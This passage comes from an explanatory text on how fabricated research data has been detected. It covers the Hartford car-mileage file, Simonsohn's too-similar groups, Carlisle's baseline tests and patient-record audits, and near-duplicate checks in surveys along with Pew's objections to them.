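Green asked *Science* to retract the paper, and the journal did so without LaCour's agreement. LaCour disputed the comparison with the national survey and stood by his results. He admitted giving false information about the study's funding and the payments to participants, and said he had deleted the raw data. The claim that he borrowed data from the survey is therefore an inference, though a strong one. Nobody has documented why he would have chosen that survey. It may have looked realistic, or it may have been at hand.

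### The car-mileage data

In the fourth case, a computer seems to have produced most of the numbers. In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman published a paper on honesty that included a field experiment at a car insurer, The Hartford. The experiment's data file covers 13,488 policies, with up to four cars each. Customers reported the current mileage of their cars on a form and signed a promise that the information was true, either at the top of the form or at the bottom. The researchers calculated the miles driven by subtracting an older reading from the new one. Customers who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 more miles (10.3%) than those who signed at the bottom. Since drivers can have a reason to understate their mileage, the researchers interpreted this as greater honesty.

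In 2020 the same five researchers and two colleagues reported that they could not replicate the paper's laboratory experiments. They also noticed that the two groups' older readings, taken long before customers were assigned to a form, differed by about 15,000 miles. They suspected that the random assignment had failed and posted the data. A group of anonymous researchers downloaded the file and found a more serious problem. They published the evidence in August 2021 with Data Colada, a blog by the behavioural scientists Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joe Simmons.

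The most visible anomaly was the distribution of miles driven. In genuine data, such as the 2010 British readings the blog uses for comparison, most cars cover a moderate distance and a few cover a very long one. In the insurance file, every distance from 0 to 50,000 miles was about equally common, and no car had driven farther. If a computer had drawn the 13,488 distances for the first car on each policy at random from that range, each band of 500 miles would contain about 135 cars, give or take 12.

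| Miles driven (first car) | Expected from random draws | In the file |
|---|---|---|
| 0–500 | 135 | 115 |
| 5,000–5,500 | 135 | 136 |
| 10,000–10,500 | 135 | 134 |
| 49,500–50,000 | 135 | 126 |
| Over 50,000 | 0 | 0 |

The largest value also fits random draws from 0 to 50,000 miles. With this many draws, the highest should fall about 4 miles short of 50,000 on average, and the highest in the file is 49,997. The average fits too, because such draws average 25,000 miles, roughly what the 2012 paper reported. The paper noted that this was about twice what an American typically drives in a year, and that the time between the readings varied and was unknown, so a reader who saw only the average had no reason to object.

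People who invent numbers in their heads favour some digits over others, as the lottery experiment by Mosimann and colleagues showed. But if a random number generator adds a number from 0 to 50,000 to an old reading, the last digit of the new reading is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, even if the old reading was round, so the new readings would pass a terminal-digit test.

Genuine readings would fail the textbook test, which checks whether all last digits are equally common. Customers wrote their mileage on a form by hand, and people often round large numbers. Suppose one customer in ten rounds to the nearest hundred miles and everyone else copies the exact figure. Then 19% of readings end in 0 and 9% end in each of the other digits. For 13,488 such readings, the chi-square statistic would be about 1,200, far above the usual threshold of 16.9. An investigator who applied the test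 without considering how people report mileage would flag the honest data and accept the fakes.

The better check is whether there are enough round numbers. Among 13,488 random readings, about 135 should end in 00, give or take 12. That number would rise to about 268 if one customer in a hundred rounded to the nearest hundred, and to about 1,470 if one in ten did. The older readings had a clear excess of numbers ending in 00. The new ones had no excess, so 17,498 was as likely as 17,500. For the new readings to be genuine, thousands of customers would have had to stop rounding altogether when they filled in the new form.

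Benford's law would have been misleading here. If all distances from 0 to 50,000 are equally likely, the digits 1 to 4 each come first about 22% of the time and the digits 5 to 9 about 2% each. That is far from what the law predicts, but most genuine data on distances over a year or two also departs far from it, because the distances cluster around a typical value.

Many of the older readings were fabricated too. Exactly half of the readings for the first car, 6,744, were in the font Calibri and the other half were in Cambria. The two halves were near copies of each other. For example, 22 customers with four cars had readings in Calibri, and each had a "twin" in Cambria whose four readings were all higher by less than 1,000 miles. Data Colada ran a million simulations under assumptions that made such similarity as likely as possible, and none produced as much. Data Colada concludes that somebody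 duplicated the genuine customers and added a random number up to 1,000 to each reading, "perhaps to mask the duplication".

The added number would have hidden the copying from anyone who searched for identical values. Copying also kept the relations among the cars on a policy realistic. But the Cambria readings lacked the usual excess of round numbers found in the Calibri readings, so the apparent disguise had removed the rounding.

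This suggests some effort to avoid detection, but nobody has confessed to it. The random generator is weaker evidence of planning, because it may have been the quickest way to fill thousands of cells, and the fabricator need not have heard of digit tests. Diekmann's students had come close to Benford's law without trying, and this fabricator may have passed the terminal-digit test without trying too.

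Data Colada are certain that the data were fabricated but say that the data alone do not show who did it. Ariely had told them that he was the only author in contact with the insurer, so they name him, someone in his laboratory and someone at the insurer as the possible fabricators. The file's properties list Ariely as its creator, but he could have pasted the insurer's data into a new file without inventing any numbers. A version he emailed to Mazar in February 2011 already contained the same mileages and both fonts, so the fabrication happened before then.

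Ariely agreed that something was wrong with the data but denied fabricating them. He said The Hartford had collected, merged and anonymised them before sending them to him. The company said in 2023 that somebody had substantially changed its data, without its knowledge, after it supplied them. Ariely said in 2024 that an inquiry by Duke University, his employer, had found no evidence that he falsified data or knowingly used false data. The origin of the numbers is still disputed.

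In *Clusterfake* (2023), the Data Colada bloggers separately alleged tampering with data from another experiment in the same paper, its first laboratory study. This would have meant altering real responses, whereas somebody generated most of the mileage readings from scratch. The post was the first of four about papers that Gino, then a professor at Harvard Business School, had co-authored. In *Data Falsificada (Part 3)*, Uri, Joe and Leif (2023) discuss a different paper and base their argument on rows that were out of order in an otherwise sorted spreadsheet. They add that, to the best of their knowledge, none of Gino's co-authors helped to collect the data in the four studies. Gino has denied falsifying data.

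### The fabricators nobody caught

A fabricator who overlooked nothing would not be among these cases, so we cannot conclude from them that fabricators always overlook something. Suppose that, of 100 fabricators, 50 are careless and 50 are careful, and that investigators catch 40% of the careless ones but only 2% of the careful ones. The public would then know of 21 fabricators, 20 careless and one careful. Anyone who studied those 21 would think that careful fabricators were rare, although they made up half of the total.

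The same bias limits what can be learned about checks from these cases. Repeated noise, missing outliers and missing round numbers are faults that somebody knew how to look for. Faults for which no check exists are absent from the record. The number of fakes a check has caught also can't show how powerful it is unless the number it missed is known. Researchers have since turned some of these clues into published tests, including Simonsohn's for averages and spreads that are too similar and the anaesthetist John Carlisle's for implausible clinical trials. But those tests also began with data that looked wrong to someone.

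Fame also affects which fabrications are discovered. Schön and LaCour made claims so striking that other researchers tried to build on them, and the mileage study was part of an influential paper that its own authors tried to replicate. A fabricated study with a dull result attracts no such effort. After the Schön report, Martin Blume, editor-in-chief at the American Physical Society, told Physics Today that the society's *Physical Review* journals very seldom got hints of fabricated data, "although we don't know what's not being caught". He also wondered why anyone would risk inventing spectacular results. Part of the answer may be that spectacular cases are the ones that come to light.

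Access to data is a third filter. Beasley's committee had the numbers in old drafts, Stapel's junior colleagues worked with him, and the other two files were public. Hartgerink and Wicherts (2016), in *Research practices and assessment of research misconduct*, argue that editors and referees pay too little attention to misconduct, and they suggest that institutions audit data. Random audits would reduce the bias, because they would also cover work that nobody suspects.

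The Stapel inquiry gives a partial view of fakes that had succeeded. Committees usually examine only the papers under suspicion or a small sample, but the three Stapel committees examined all of his work. Most of the fraudulent papers they found had passed peer review, and some had stood for years. The questionnaires and data from his oldest studies, done in Amsterdam, no longer existed, so the count of 55 fraudulent papers may be too low. The inquiry also covers only one fabricator, and the committees examined his work only because three junior colleagues had reported him.

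## Published tests for impossible summaries and implausible trials

Anyone could download LaCour's survey and the insurance file, but most researchers don't post their data, and many don't send them when asked. *Recovering data from summary statistics* (Heathers, Anaya and colleagues, 2018) cites an attempt in which 141 authors were asked for their data and only 38 sent them. From 2012 on, researchers published several fraud checks that need only the averages and other summaries printed in a paper.

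### Averages and spreads that cannot exist

GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means) checks whether a reported average of whole numbers is possible for the sample size. If 25 people give whole-number mood ratings, their average must be a multiple of 1/25, or 0.04, so it can be 6.96 or 7.00 but not 6.98.

With 25 people, only 25 of the 100 two-digit decimal endings can occur, so GRIM would catch about 75% of averages invented at random. With 80 people it would catch about 20%. With 100 or more it would catch none, because every two-decimal average is possible. Averaging several questions weakens the test in the same way. If 25 people answer four questions each, the average of all 100 answers moves in steps of 0.01.

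Brown and Heathers (2017), in *The GRIM Test*, tried the method on 260 recent psychology articles. They could apply it to 71 of them, and 36 of those contained at least one impossible average. That is far too many for fraud to be the usual explanation. A single skipped question can make an average fail the test. If one of the 25 people skipped the question and the paper doesn't mention it, the other 24 answers might total 83, and an honest author will report their average, 83/24 = 3.458, as 3.46.

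A companion test, GRIMMER, checks the standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of spread. For 25 answers it is

SD² = (sum of squared answers − total²/25) / 24

Suppose 25 whole-number answers average 3.48, so they total 87. The sum of their squares is also a whole number, and it must be odd because the total is odd and squaring a whole number doesn't change whether it is odd or even. A sum of squares of 351 gives an SD of 1.42, and the next possible sum, 353, gives 1.45, so an SD of 1.43 or 1.44 can't occur.

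Neither test uses the limits of the scale. If ten people answer on a scale from 1 to 5 and average 3.0, their answers are most spread out when five choose 1 and five choose 5. The SD is then 2.11, so a reported SD of 2.5 is impossible even if the average passes GRIM.

SPRITE (sample parameter reconstruction via iterative techniques) takes such limits into account by trying to build a data set that fits the published numbers. The program starts with random answers that have the right average. It then picks two answers and raises one and lowers the other by the same amount, which keeps the average the same. Turning a 2 and a 4 into a 1 and a 5 increases the spread, and turning them into two 3s reduces it. The program repeats this until the SD matches or it stops without a match. Because the search is partly random, failing to find a match doesn't prove that none exists. Slower programs such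 as CORVIDS, or CLOSURE in the software package *unsum*, list every possible data set, so they can show whether any fits.

Heathers and colleagues tried SPRITE on papers by the food psychologist Brian Wansink. In one, 45 schoolchildren took an average of 19.4 carrots each, with an SD of 19.9. SPRITE could match these figures only if some children took at least about 40 carrots, and if none took more than that, nearly every child must have taken either none or about 40. Wansink explained in a later correction that the carrots were "matchstick carrots", each a quarter of a carrot, which made such numbers realistic. The correction also changed every average in the table, and the journal eventually retracted the paper, citing a problem with how it attributed its funding.

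Another of the papers contains a contradiction that readers can find without software. It reports that men rated steak as a comfort food at 3.2 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5, and that 77% of them gave it a 4 or a 5. Even if all of those men chose 4 and all the others chose 1, the average would be 0.77 × 4 + 0.23 × 1 = 3.31. At least one of the figures is wrong, but the arithmetic doesn't show whether anyone invented it.

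### Groups that are too alike

Fisher objected that Mendel's counts matched a theory too closely. Simonsohn (2012), in *Just post it*, applied the same reasoning to experiments in which groups of people were too similar to each other. He described two cases, each revealed by a different statistic.

In a study by the social psychologist Lawrence Sanna and colleagues, three groups of 15 people poured hot sauce for a stranger to taste. One group had climbed onto a stage, one had gone down into the orchestra pit and one had stayed at normal height. The average amount ranged from 39.7 to 85.7 grams, but the three standard deviations (SDs) were 24.58, 25.09 and 25.65. Even if the true spread is the same in every group, SDs measured on only 15 people each should themselves have a standard deviation of roughly SD/√(2n) = 25.11/√30 ≈ 4.6, but here it was 0.54.

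Simonsohn simulated the experiment 100,000 times, and only 1.3% of the simulations gave SDs this similar. He didn't consider this enough to suspect misconduct. But two other experiments in the paper also had unusually similar SDs, and only 15 of 100,000 simulated papers matched all three. The simulations assumed that the groups' true SDs were identical, which favours the researchers, since any real difference would make similar SDs even less likely.

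In the other case, the averages were too alike. Dirk Smeesters, a professor of consumer behaviour in Rotterdam, reported an experiment in which 169 people in 12 groups took a 20-question quiz after getting their instructions in a red, blue or white folder. His theory predicted that six groups would do well and six badly. The six good groups averaged between 11.43 and 12.07 correct answers. With about 14 people in each group and an SD of nearly 3, chance alone should scatter the averages by about 0.8, but they scattered by 0.23. The six bad groups were just as uniform. Only 21 of 100,000 simulations produced averages this close together.

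Simonsohn had noticed both patterns before he tested them, and anyone who looks through enough papers will find some remarkable coincidences. He therefore checked other papers by the same researchers and found the same patterns. He also compared their results with other people's. In similar experiments by other psychologists, the SDs varied far more than in Sanna's.

He then asked for the raw data, which let him test for patterns that averages can't show. In the folder experiment, the most common score in each group occurred only two or three times. That was too few repeats, much as imagined coin tosses contain too few long runs. Simulations rarely produced so few repeats, and those that did were only slightly more likely than others to have similar averages. The lack of repeats was therefore evidence largely independent of the similar averages.

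Another data set from Smeesters recorded how much people would pay for two nearly identical T-shirts. People who offer more for one shirt should offer more for the other, and when Simonsohn repeated the study the correlation was 0.80. In Smeesters's data it was −0.67. People also strongly favour round prices, but Smeesters's data contained no more multiples of five than random numbers would. The car-mileage file lacked round numbers too.

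Smeesters told a university committee that he might have miscoded two quiz questions and that he had excluded inattentive participants. Simonsohn answered that miscoding adds noise, making averages less alike, and that the exclusions couldn't explain the pattern either. *Stats Can Trip Up Scientific Data Fabricators* (Gever, 2012) reports that Smeesters denied inventing data but admitted leaving out results that weakened his hypotheses, and said he had lost the original files in a computer crash. Smeesters and Sanna both resigned after inquiries, according to The Scientist's *Another victim of suspicious data*. The title of Simonsohn's draft uses the phrase "fabricated data", but the abstract of the published version calls the cases "suspected fraud".

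Simonsohn picked both cases because their numbers looked odd, so they don't show how often this kind of test succeeds. Researchers later measured its success rate on data that other scientists had been paid to fake.

### Baseline tables in randomised trials

Simonsohn had to assume that certain groups should be alike. A randomised trial guarantees this by design, because chance decides which patients get which treatment. Most trial reports begin with a baseline table that gives each group's average age, weight and so on before treatment. Any differences between the groups in that table should be due to chance.

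John Carlisle's test checks whether the differences between a trial's groups at baseline are too large or too small to be likely by chance. For each variable, it calculates a p-value, which in an honest trial is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A value near 0 means the groups are very different, and a value near 1 means they are very similar. In a trial with two groups of 50 patients whose ages have an SD of 10 years, chance typically separates the average ages by about 10 × √(2/50) = 2 years. If they differ by only 0.1 years, the p-value is 0.96, which can easily happen by chance.

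The test becomes powerful when it combines variables. It converts each p-value into a z-score, the matching position on a standard bell curve, and combines k of them as

Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ) / √k

A p-value of 0.96 corresponds to a z-score of 1.75. Five variables with this value give a combined Z of 3.9, and chance produces a result at least that high about once in 22,000 trials.

In *Can we trust the data*, Carlisle (2024) traces his interest in false data to a review of 737 trials of drugs against nausea after surgery. The most prolific fabricator in this field was the Japanese anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii. In 2012 Carlisle published an analysis of 168 of Fujii's trials, which found baseline figures that random allocation was extremely unlikely to produce. Fujii has more than 180 retractions, and Science Integrity Digest reports that 126 of his papers were "totally fabricated". The number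 of trials he published helped to expose him, because a test that gives only weak evidence about a single trial can be decisive when applied to 168 of them.

Carlisle next applied the method to other researchers' trials. His 2017 survey covered 5,087 trials from eight journals, with 72,261 averages of 29,789 variables. The Pharmaceutical Journal reported that more than 80 trials had extreme p-values. That was about 1.6% of the trials that journals had not already retracted, according to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (Mo, Arora and colleagues, 2026).

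An extreme result can have several innocent causes, one of which is correlation. The formula for Z assumes that the variables are independent, but tall patients tend to be heavy, so two groups that happen to match in height will probably match in weight too. If the five z-scores in the example had correlations of 0.5 with each other, the result would occur about once in 84 trials rather than once in 22,000. If the five variables were really the same measurement under different names, the combined evidence would be no stronger than the original 0.96.

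Rounding can also make groups look too similar. In *Characteristics of baseline frequency data in spinal RCTs*, Levayer, Chew and colleagues (2023) consider a trial with 200 patients in each group and ages with an SD of 10. They estimate that if the journal rounds average ages to whole numbers, the p-value will exceed 0.99 about 70% of the time. The correct figure is nearer 37%, because averages less than a year apart can still round to different numbers. Without rounding, it would be 1%. Carlisle deals with this by simulating the rounding and using, for each variable, whichever calculation gives the least extreme p-value.

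An honest mistake can make groups look far too different. Authors sometimes report the standard error, which describes the uncertainty of an average, as the SD, which is much larger. In the example with 50 patients per group, an age difference of 2 years is ordinary. But if the table gives the standard error of 1.4 as the SD, the same difference appears to be about seven times what chance would typically produce.

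Sometimes the test correctly detects non-random allocation in a trial where nobody fabricated data. It gave a p-value below 10⁻²¹ for PREDIMED, an influential trial of the Mediterranean diet, whose authors then retracted and republished their paper. Of the false data Carlisle had detected up to then, PREDIMED was the only case he didn't attribute to deceit.

Levayer and colleagues looked at 167 trials from spine journals, using only counts, such as the number of women in each group, to avoid the rounding problem. The results were close to what honest randomisation would produce. Five trials had p-values above 0.99, more than expected by chance. One came from a group whose work other researchers had already challenged. Another had balanced its patients across countries by design, which makes groups more alike, and a third had only 15 patients per group, too few for the calculation to be accurate.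 The remaining two had no obvious explanation, but chance alone would produce about two.

The test also checks only the baseline table. If researchers randomise real patients and then change the outcome data, that table will be genuine and the test will not detect the fraud.

### From summaries to patient records

As Mo and colleagues point out, GRIM and SPRITE miss invented patient data if the fabricator calculates the statistics correctly, because any 25 whole numbers, real or invented, have a possible average and SD. Simonsohn's and Carlisle's tests can still catch such data, since invented rows can produce groups that are too alike. Smeesters, for example, had a spreadsheet, but its averages were still suspicious.

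Investigators responded by asking for the spreadsheets, which allow many more tests, including tests of how variables relate to each other. In 2013 Data Colada described a study whose posted data showed a correlation of −0.27 between shame and embarrassment, two emotions that normally go together. The file also contained decimals and negative numbers, although the paper had described a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 10. The paper was later retracted.

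The largest test of this approach was at the journal *Anaesthesia*, where Carlisle is an editor. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) reports on 526 trials submitted between February 2017 and March 2020. Carlisle called a trial a "zombie" if its false data were so extensive that he thought a journal would have had to retract it.

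| | Trials | With false data | "Zombie" trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records available | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| No patient records | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

The gap between the rows is so wide that Carlisle must have missed many false data sets where he had only a manuscript. But the 44% doesn't apply to medical trials in general, because he didn't choose the 153 at random. Until early 2019 the journal asked for records only when it had grounds for suspicion, such as copied text, incredible results or an author's earlier false data. It then began to ask routinely for the records of trials from seven countries that submitted many: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. It also asked for the records of provisionally accepted trials from any country.

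Suspicion doesn't explain the whole rate, since a little over 40% of the records that arrived under the routine policy also contained false data. The severity of the problems varied by country. Of the 29 sets of records that came from outside the seven countries under that policy, about 12 contained false data, close to the overall share, but Carlisle classed only one as a zombie. He classed 34 of the 108 sets from the seven countries that way. In the paper, he asks whether his expectations could have magnified the difference, because he judged the same flaw more harshly in authors he already distrusted.

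"False" is also broader than "fabricated", because it covers incorrect calculations as well as duplicated rows and impossible values. Carlisle called trials "zombie" when he thought their authors had either lied or been incompetent. Mo and colleagues describe the 26% as trials with fabricated data, which is more than he claimed.

The audit also suggests that the baseline test is weak on single trials. Of the 526 trials, 25 had baseline p-values below 0.01, and Carlisle found false data in 12 of those 25. He found false data in 73 trials overall, so the test would have caught about 16% of them. It would also have flagged 13 of the 453 trials in which he found nothing wrong, or about 3%. Both figures are rough, because most of the 453 trials came without records and some of them probably had false data too.

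He often found copied data in the files. One spreadsheet contained repeated sequences of numbers, which he noticed only at the paper's fourth revision. The authors then said that a medical student had made up the data. In another spreadsheet, with 536 rows and 91 columns, he found copied blocks by sorting the patients by age, height and weight. This took him more than 24 hours, and the journal had already published the trial. In three trials by the same authors, some patients appeared more than once with a changed age, height or weight, which he discovered only when he compared the three files side by side.

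Occasionally the manuscript alone was enough to detect a problem. One trial reported 32 percentages as fractions, such as 26 out of 100 patients, and every numerator was even. If odd and even counts are equally likely, the chance of that is 1 in 2³², or about one in four billion. Carlisle happened to notice the pattern, which no standard test checks for.

In *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024) re-examined 209 of the submissions. The original investigation had found 35 of them so flawed that they would have warranted retraction, and the journal had patient records for all 35. None of the other warning signs the researchers checked, such as sample size, funding and registration, reliably picked out these trials. Readers of published trials rarely have patient records, and INSPECT-SR, a set of 21 trustworthiness checks, is meant for them. Cochrane, an organisation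 that reviews medical evidence, endorsed the checks in October 2025. Mo and colleagues caution that INSPECT-SR can't detect statistically plausible fabrication on its own.

### Comparing the hospitals within a trial

A trial's sponsor has the patient records from the start and can use them to compare each hospital with all the others while the trial is still running. This is called central statistical monitoring, and Buyse and colleagues set out the idea in the 1990s.

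de Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring*, tested it on a stroke trial from that period with 7,040 patients in 60 centres. One centre had reported on 438 patients, most of whom were real people with the disease but had never received the study drugs. The analyst knew that the trial contained fraud, but not where or of what kind. The software ran 838 statistical tests on each centre and combined them into one score.

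The fraudulent centre had the second most unusual data. Its patients' blood pressures and laboratory values varied too little, both from person to person and from visit to visit, and it had reported no minor side effects. The centre with the most unusual data was innocent and had enrolled older and sicker patients. Five of the 60 centres crossed the 5% threshold, and about three would do so by chance. The scores could not have proved fraud, and the proof came from blood samples. But the software would have flagged the centre by May 1991, about a year before the trial's organisers began their own statistical assessment of it.

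Most of the researchers worked for CluePoints, which sells the software, and their cleaned-up database made the task easier. *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trials* (Kirkwood and Hackshaw, 2011) reports a more mixed result from adding invented patients to a trial. The programs caught patients whose values were all too close to the average but missed several others, either because the fakes did not fit the programs' assumptions or because there were too few of them in one hospital.

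Central monitoring also needs several hospitals to compare. All 35 of the seriously flawed trials that Bramley and colleagues examined were single-centre.

### Whether fabricators learned from the tests

Researchers have worried since these tests first appeared that fabricators would learn to pass them. When Simonsohn's draft appeared, the economist Chris Blattman commented on his blog that someone who understood the detection algorithm could produce better fakes. Judging by the students he had caught, he thought fabricators might be too lazy or dim to do so, but he added that he probably caught only the lazy and dim ones. Carlisle similarly remarked that if he automated his spreadsheet methods to save time, authors could also use them to check their data, "authentic or not".

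Simonsohn was more optimistic, arguing that a fabricator needs to know both how the measured quantity behaves and how chance affects samples, and that the risk of detection might be the best deterrent. De Viron and colleagues likewise expect fraud to become rarer once investigators know they are being monitored. By 2026, Mo and colleagues stated as fact that detection and evasion "co-evolve", but they cite no study of fabricators adapting to checks.

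No study has shown that real fabricators changed their data in response to GRIM, Simonsohn's test or Carlisle's, and it would be hard to show. If a test flagged 2% of trials one year and 1% five years later, half of the fabricators might have stopped fabricating or learned to pass the test. To find out which, researchers would have to examine both sets of trials with another check that the fabricators didn't know about. The *Anaesthesia* audit can't be used for this because the journal changed its methods halfway through and found more false data as a result.

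One journal's requests for data give some evidence of how authors in general react to a known check. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2025) describes nine months in which *Anaesthesia* routinely requested patient records. Of 68 groups of authors, 59 sent them. Six groups reported mistakes they had found in their own manuscripts after the request. One group withdrew its paper without sending any data, which it could have done for any number of reasons. The corrections suggest that honest authors check their work more carefully when they expect somebody to look at it.

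Rejected authors can send a fake to another journal, which is easier than improving it. Bramley and colleagues found that researchers had resubmitted 23 of the 35 seriously flawed trials, 17 without changes and 6 with changes that could have been honest corrections or attempts to hide the problem. Carlisle counted 24 trials with false data that were later published, including 15 zombie trials. *Anaesthesia* published three of the 24, two of them after the authors had corrected what the editors believed were honest mistakes.

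## Survey interviewers who copy real interviews

A survey company, like the sponsor of a clinical trial, has every individual record from the start and knows who collected it. But interviewers often work far from any supervisor, and many earn a fee for each completed interview. Bredl, Storfinger and Menold, in *A Literature Review of Methods to Detect Fabricated Survey Data*, report that the estimated share of fabricated interviews in large surveys rarely exceeds 5%. The share can be much higher in small surveys with few interviewers.

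### What interviewers get right and wrong

Early studies of faked interviews mostly used data that students had invented for the research. Schräpler and Wagner (2005), in *Characteristics and impact of faked interviews in surveys*, examined real cases from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which interviews the same households every year. A longer version, *Identification, Characteristics and Impact of Faked Interviews in Surveys* (2003), describes 184 personal interviews that nine interviewers invented, about 0.6% of the total. Staff identified most of them by comparing one year's answers with the next year's.

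The interviewers were good at estimating how real respondents would answer single factual questions. In the first samples, 55% of the invented respondents worked full time, compared with 47% of the real ones, and the shares in other kinds of employment were also close. The interviewers were less accurate about opinions. Half of the invented respondents ranked inflation as the most important political issue, compared with 23% of the real ones.

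They could also reproduce the obvious relation between gross and net income, which had a correlation of 0.95 in the real interviews and 0.92 in the invented ones. Gross income and years of education had a correlation of 0.34 in the real interviews and almost exactly 0 in the invented ones. This comparison includes only 27 invented interviews, too few to be sure that the relation was missing.

The invented years of education must also have been unusual in themselves. Adding 27 uncorrelated records to 699 real ones should have lowered the overall correlation only from 0.34 to about 0.33, but it fell to 0.27. In a regression on 546 interviews, including the 26 invented ones lowered the estimated rise in income for each extra year of education from about 7% to about 1%.

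Bredl and colleagues reviewed this study and three older German ones and concluded that fabricators usually match marginal distributions well but struggle with more complex relations. Fabrication damages results to varying degrees. In one of the older studies, Rainer Schnell replaced 220 of 3,052 real interviews with ones invented by students and colleagues. Averages and proportions hardly changed, and regression results changed only slightly.

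A much larger set of real fabrications suggests that interviewers can also get the relations between variables right. Castorena, Cohen and colleagues (2023, *How Worried Should We Be?*) ran a national survey in Venezuela in 2016 and 2017. Their auditors identified 460 fabricated interviews during fieldwork and had them replaced with real ones. The researchers then swapped 420 of the fabricated interviews back in for real interviews with people of the same sex, age group and area. Although 28% of the data was now fabricated, none of the coefficients in two standard political models changed significantly. However, the link between education and political tolerance was no longer significant at the usual threshold.

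These interviewers had real answers to imitate. Of the 79 who worked on the survey, 46 fabricated interviews, and half of those had conducted at least five real ones first. On average they delivered about 10 invented interviews and 21 real ones, whereas the German fabricators had invented about three quarters of theirs. Castorena and colleagues conclude that the interviewers copied the patterns they had heard. But they acknowledge that the interviewers may already have known these patterns from earlier surveys, and may have conducted real interviews first only to avoid suspicion.

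### Measuring near-copies

Copying a real interview is a more reliable way to get the relations between answers right, because one person's answers already fit together. Kuriakose and Robbins (2015), in *Don't Get Duped*, point out that copying can also defeat checks based on Benford's law and searches for respondents who give the same answer to many questions in a row. An interviewer can reuse an interview, but office staff usually do the copying of data rows because they have access to the file. Blasius (2018), in *Fabrication of interview data*, argues that employees of some survey institutes have fabricated entire interviews by copying and pasting.

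Exact copies are easy to find. *Detection of duplicates in the Survey Data Recycling project* (Powałko, 2019) uses a simple model in which all questions are independent and have two possible answers. With 40 questions, a survey would need about 148,000 respondents to have even a 1% chance of containing two identical interviews by coincidence. But a fabricator can hide a copy from a search for identical rows by changing a single answer.

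Kuriakose and Robbins therefore looked for near-copies. Their program compares each respondent's answers with everyone else's and records the highest share that match those of any one other person. In this invented example, four people answer ten questions on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Respondent | Answers | Same as A | Same as B | Same as C | Same as D | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
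| A | 2 4 1 5 3 2 4 1 3 5 | – | 9 | 4 | 3 | 90% |
| B | 2 4 1 5 3 2 4 1 3 2 | 9 | – | 4 | 3 | 90% |
| C | 3 4 2 5 1 2 3 1 4 4 | 4 | 4 | – | 1 | 40% |
| D | 1 2 1 4 3 5 4 2 2 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | – | 30% |

Interviews A and B differ only in the last answer, so either could be a copy of the other. The program gives the original and the copy the same score, so if somebody copied each of 25 interviews once, it would flag all 50 interviews.

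To find out how high the score gets in honest data, Kuriakose and Robbins simulated 100,000 surveys, each with 1,000 respondents and 100 yes-or-no questions. The average score was 66%, and no respondent scored above 85%. In two long-running American surveys with a reputation for quality, only 35 people scored above 85%, fewer than one in 2,000. The researchers decided that a survey probably contained fabricated data if more than 5% of its respondents scored above 85%.

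They applied this rule to 1,008 national surveys from major international projects. A later talk, *New Frontiers in Detecting Data Fabrication* (Robbins 2018), reports that about 17% of the surveys had 5% or more of their respondents above the cutoff. This is the source of the claim that nearly one survey in five showed substantial duplication. The figure was about 4% in OECD countries, which are mostly rich, and 26% elsewhere.

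### Pew's objections

Some of these surveys came from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. In Pew's reply, *Evaluating a New Proposal for Detecting Data Falsification in Surveys*, Simmons, Mercer and colleagues (2016) argued that an honest survey can have any number of respondents above the cutoff. The number depends on how many questions the survey has, how many answers each allows, how many people take part and how similar they are.

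They objected in part to the simulations, which apparently assumed that every question split people evenly. Two people who answer such questions at random agree on half of them on average. But if 90% of people give the same answer to each question, two honest respondents agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the questions on average. With 1,000 respondents and 100 questions, nearly everyone would then match another respondent on more than 85% of the questions.

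Simmons and colleagues repeated the simulations with a different random split for each question. With 20 questions and 1,000 respondents, 91% of respondents in the median survey scored above the cutoff. With 60 questions, 15% did. Even with 120 questions, more than a third of the simulated surveys had some respondents above the cutoff, and in those surveys 2% to 14% of respondents were above it.

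More respondents also mean more chances of a match. With 20 evenly split questions, increasing the number of respondents from 500 to 2,500 raised the median share above the cutoff from 10% to 40%. To test the effect of the number of possible answers, the researchers drew random sets of questions from one of the two American surveys that Kuriakose and Robbins had treated as clean. In the median set of 80 questions with two to four possible answers each, 25% of respondents scored above the cutoff.

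The number of high scores also depends on the population surveyed. Simmons and colleagues drew sets of questions of every kind from the same American survey and from a Lebanese one that had also passed the test. Hardly any American respondents scored above the cutoff unless the set had only 20 questions. High scores were more common among Lebanese respondents, even in sets of 100 or 120 questions.

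Pew also found high matches in its own US telephone surveys, where fabrication is unlikely because supervisors listen in on the interviewers. In four political surveys, between 12% and 39% of respondents scored above the cutoff. In a survey about religion, 39% of Mormons matched another Mormon on more than 85% of the 41 questions. The figure was 33% for atheists, 31% for Southern Baptists and 1% for Jews.

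In an appendix, Pew Research Center (2016) analysed 367 of its international surveys. Surveys with more respondents had more near-copies, and those with more questions with at least five possible answers had fewer. The total number of questions had no significant effect, although it had a large effect in the simulations.

Robbins answered in Good Authority's *Yes, you can trust international surveys. Mostly* (2016). He wrote that the cutoff was "not a magic number" and suited the kinds of surveys he and Kuriakose had analysed, but not every survey. He added that a flag was a reason to investigate, and he accepted that the flag on Pew's religion survey was a false alarm. He also mentioned a second test they had proposed, which doesn't depend on the cutoff. In honest data, respondents' scores should follow a Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many random values. A reader of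 the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *Can you trust international surveys* (2016) noticed that Pew had examined only the cutoff, not the distribution.

Pew showed convincingly that a single cutoff for all surveys will flag some honest ones. Its American telephone surveys had only about 30 to 50 questions, so they are weaker evidence about the 1,008 international surveys, which had at least 75, according to a passage quoted in Good Authority's *Can you trust international surveys*. The Lebanese data and the American questions with few possible answers are better counterexamples, because they produced high scores even in long questionnaires.

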